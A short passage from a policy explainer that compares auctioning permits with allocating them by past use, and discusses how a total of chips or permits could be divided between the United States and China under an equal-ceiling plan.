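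In an auction, the government would collect the $10 billion itself. A, B and C would object to buying permits for work they can now do without them. D might prefer an auction to permits based on past use, because it would have to buy permits under either method and an auction would make its rivals pay too. Taxpayers would gain most, but they are less organized than the companies. An auction could let the richest company buy enough permits to shut out the others, so the government would need to limit how many each company could hold, as Alaska did with halibut quota.

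Dividing a total between countries would be harder still, because no government has the authority over them to hold an auction. The United States would gain from shares based on past use or existing chips, and China would gain from equal shares. The countries that fish for mackerel have argued over a similar choice since 2010 and have kept catching too much. Plan A gives both countries the same ceiling, which is a form of equal division, and the United States would have to accept it while it was ahead.
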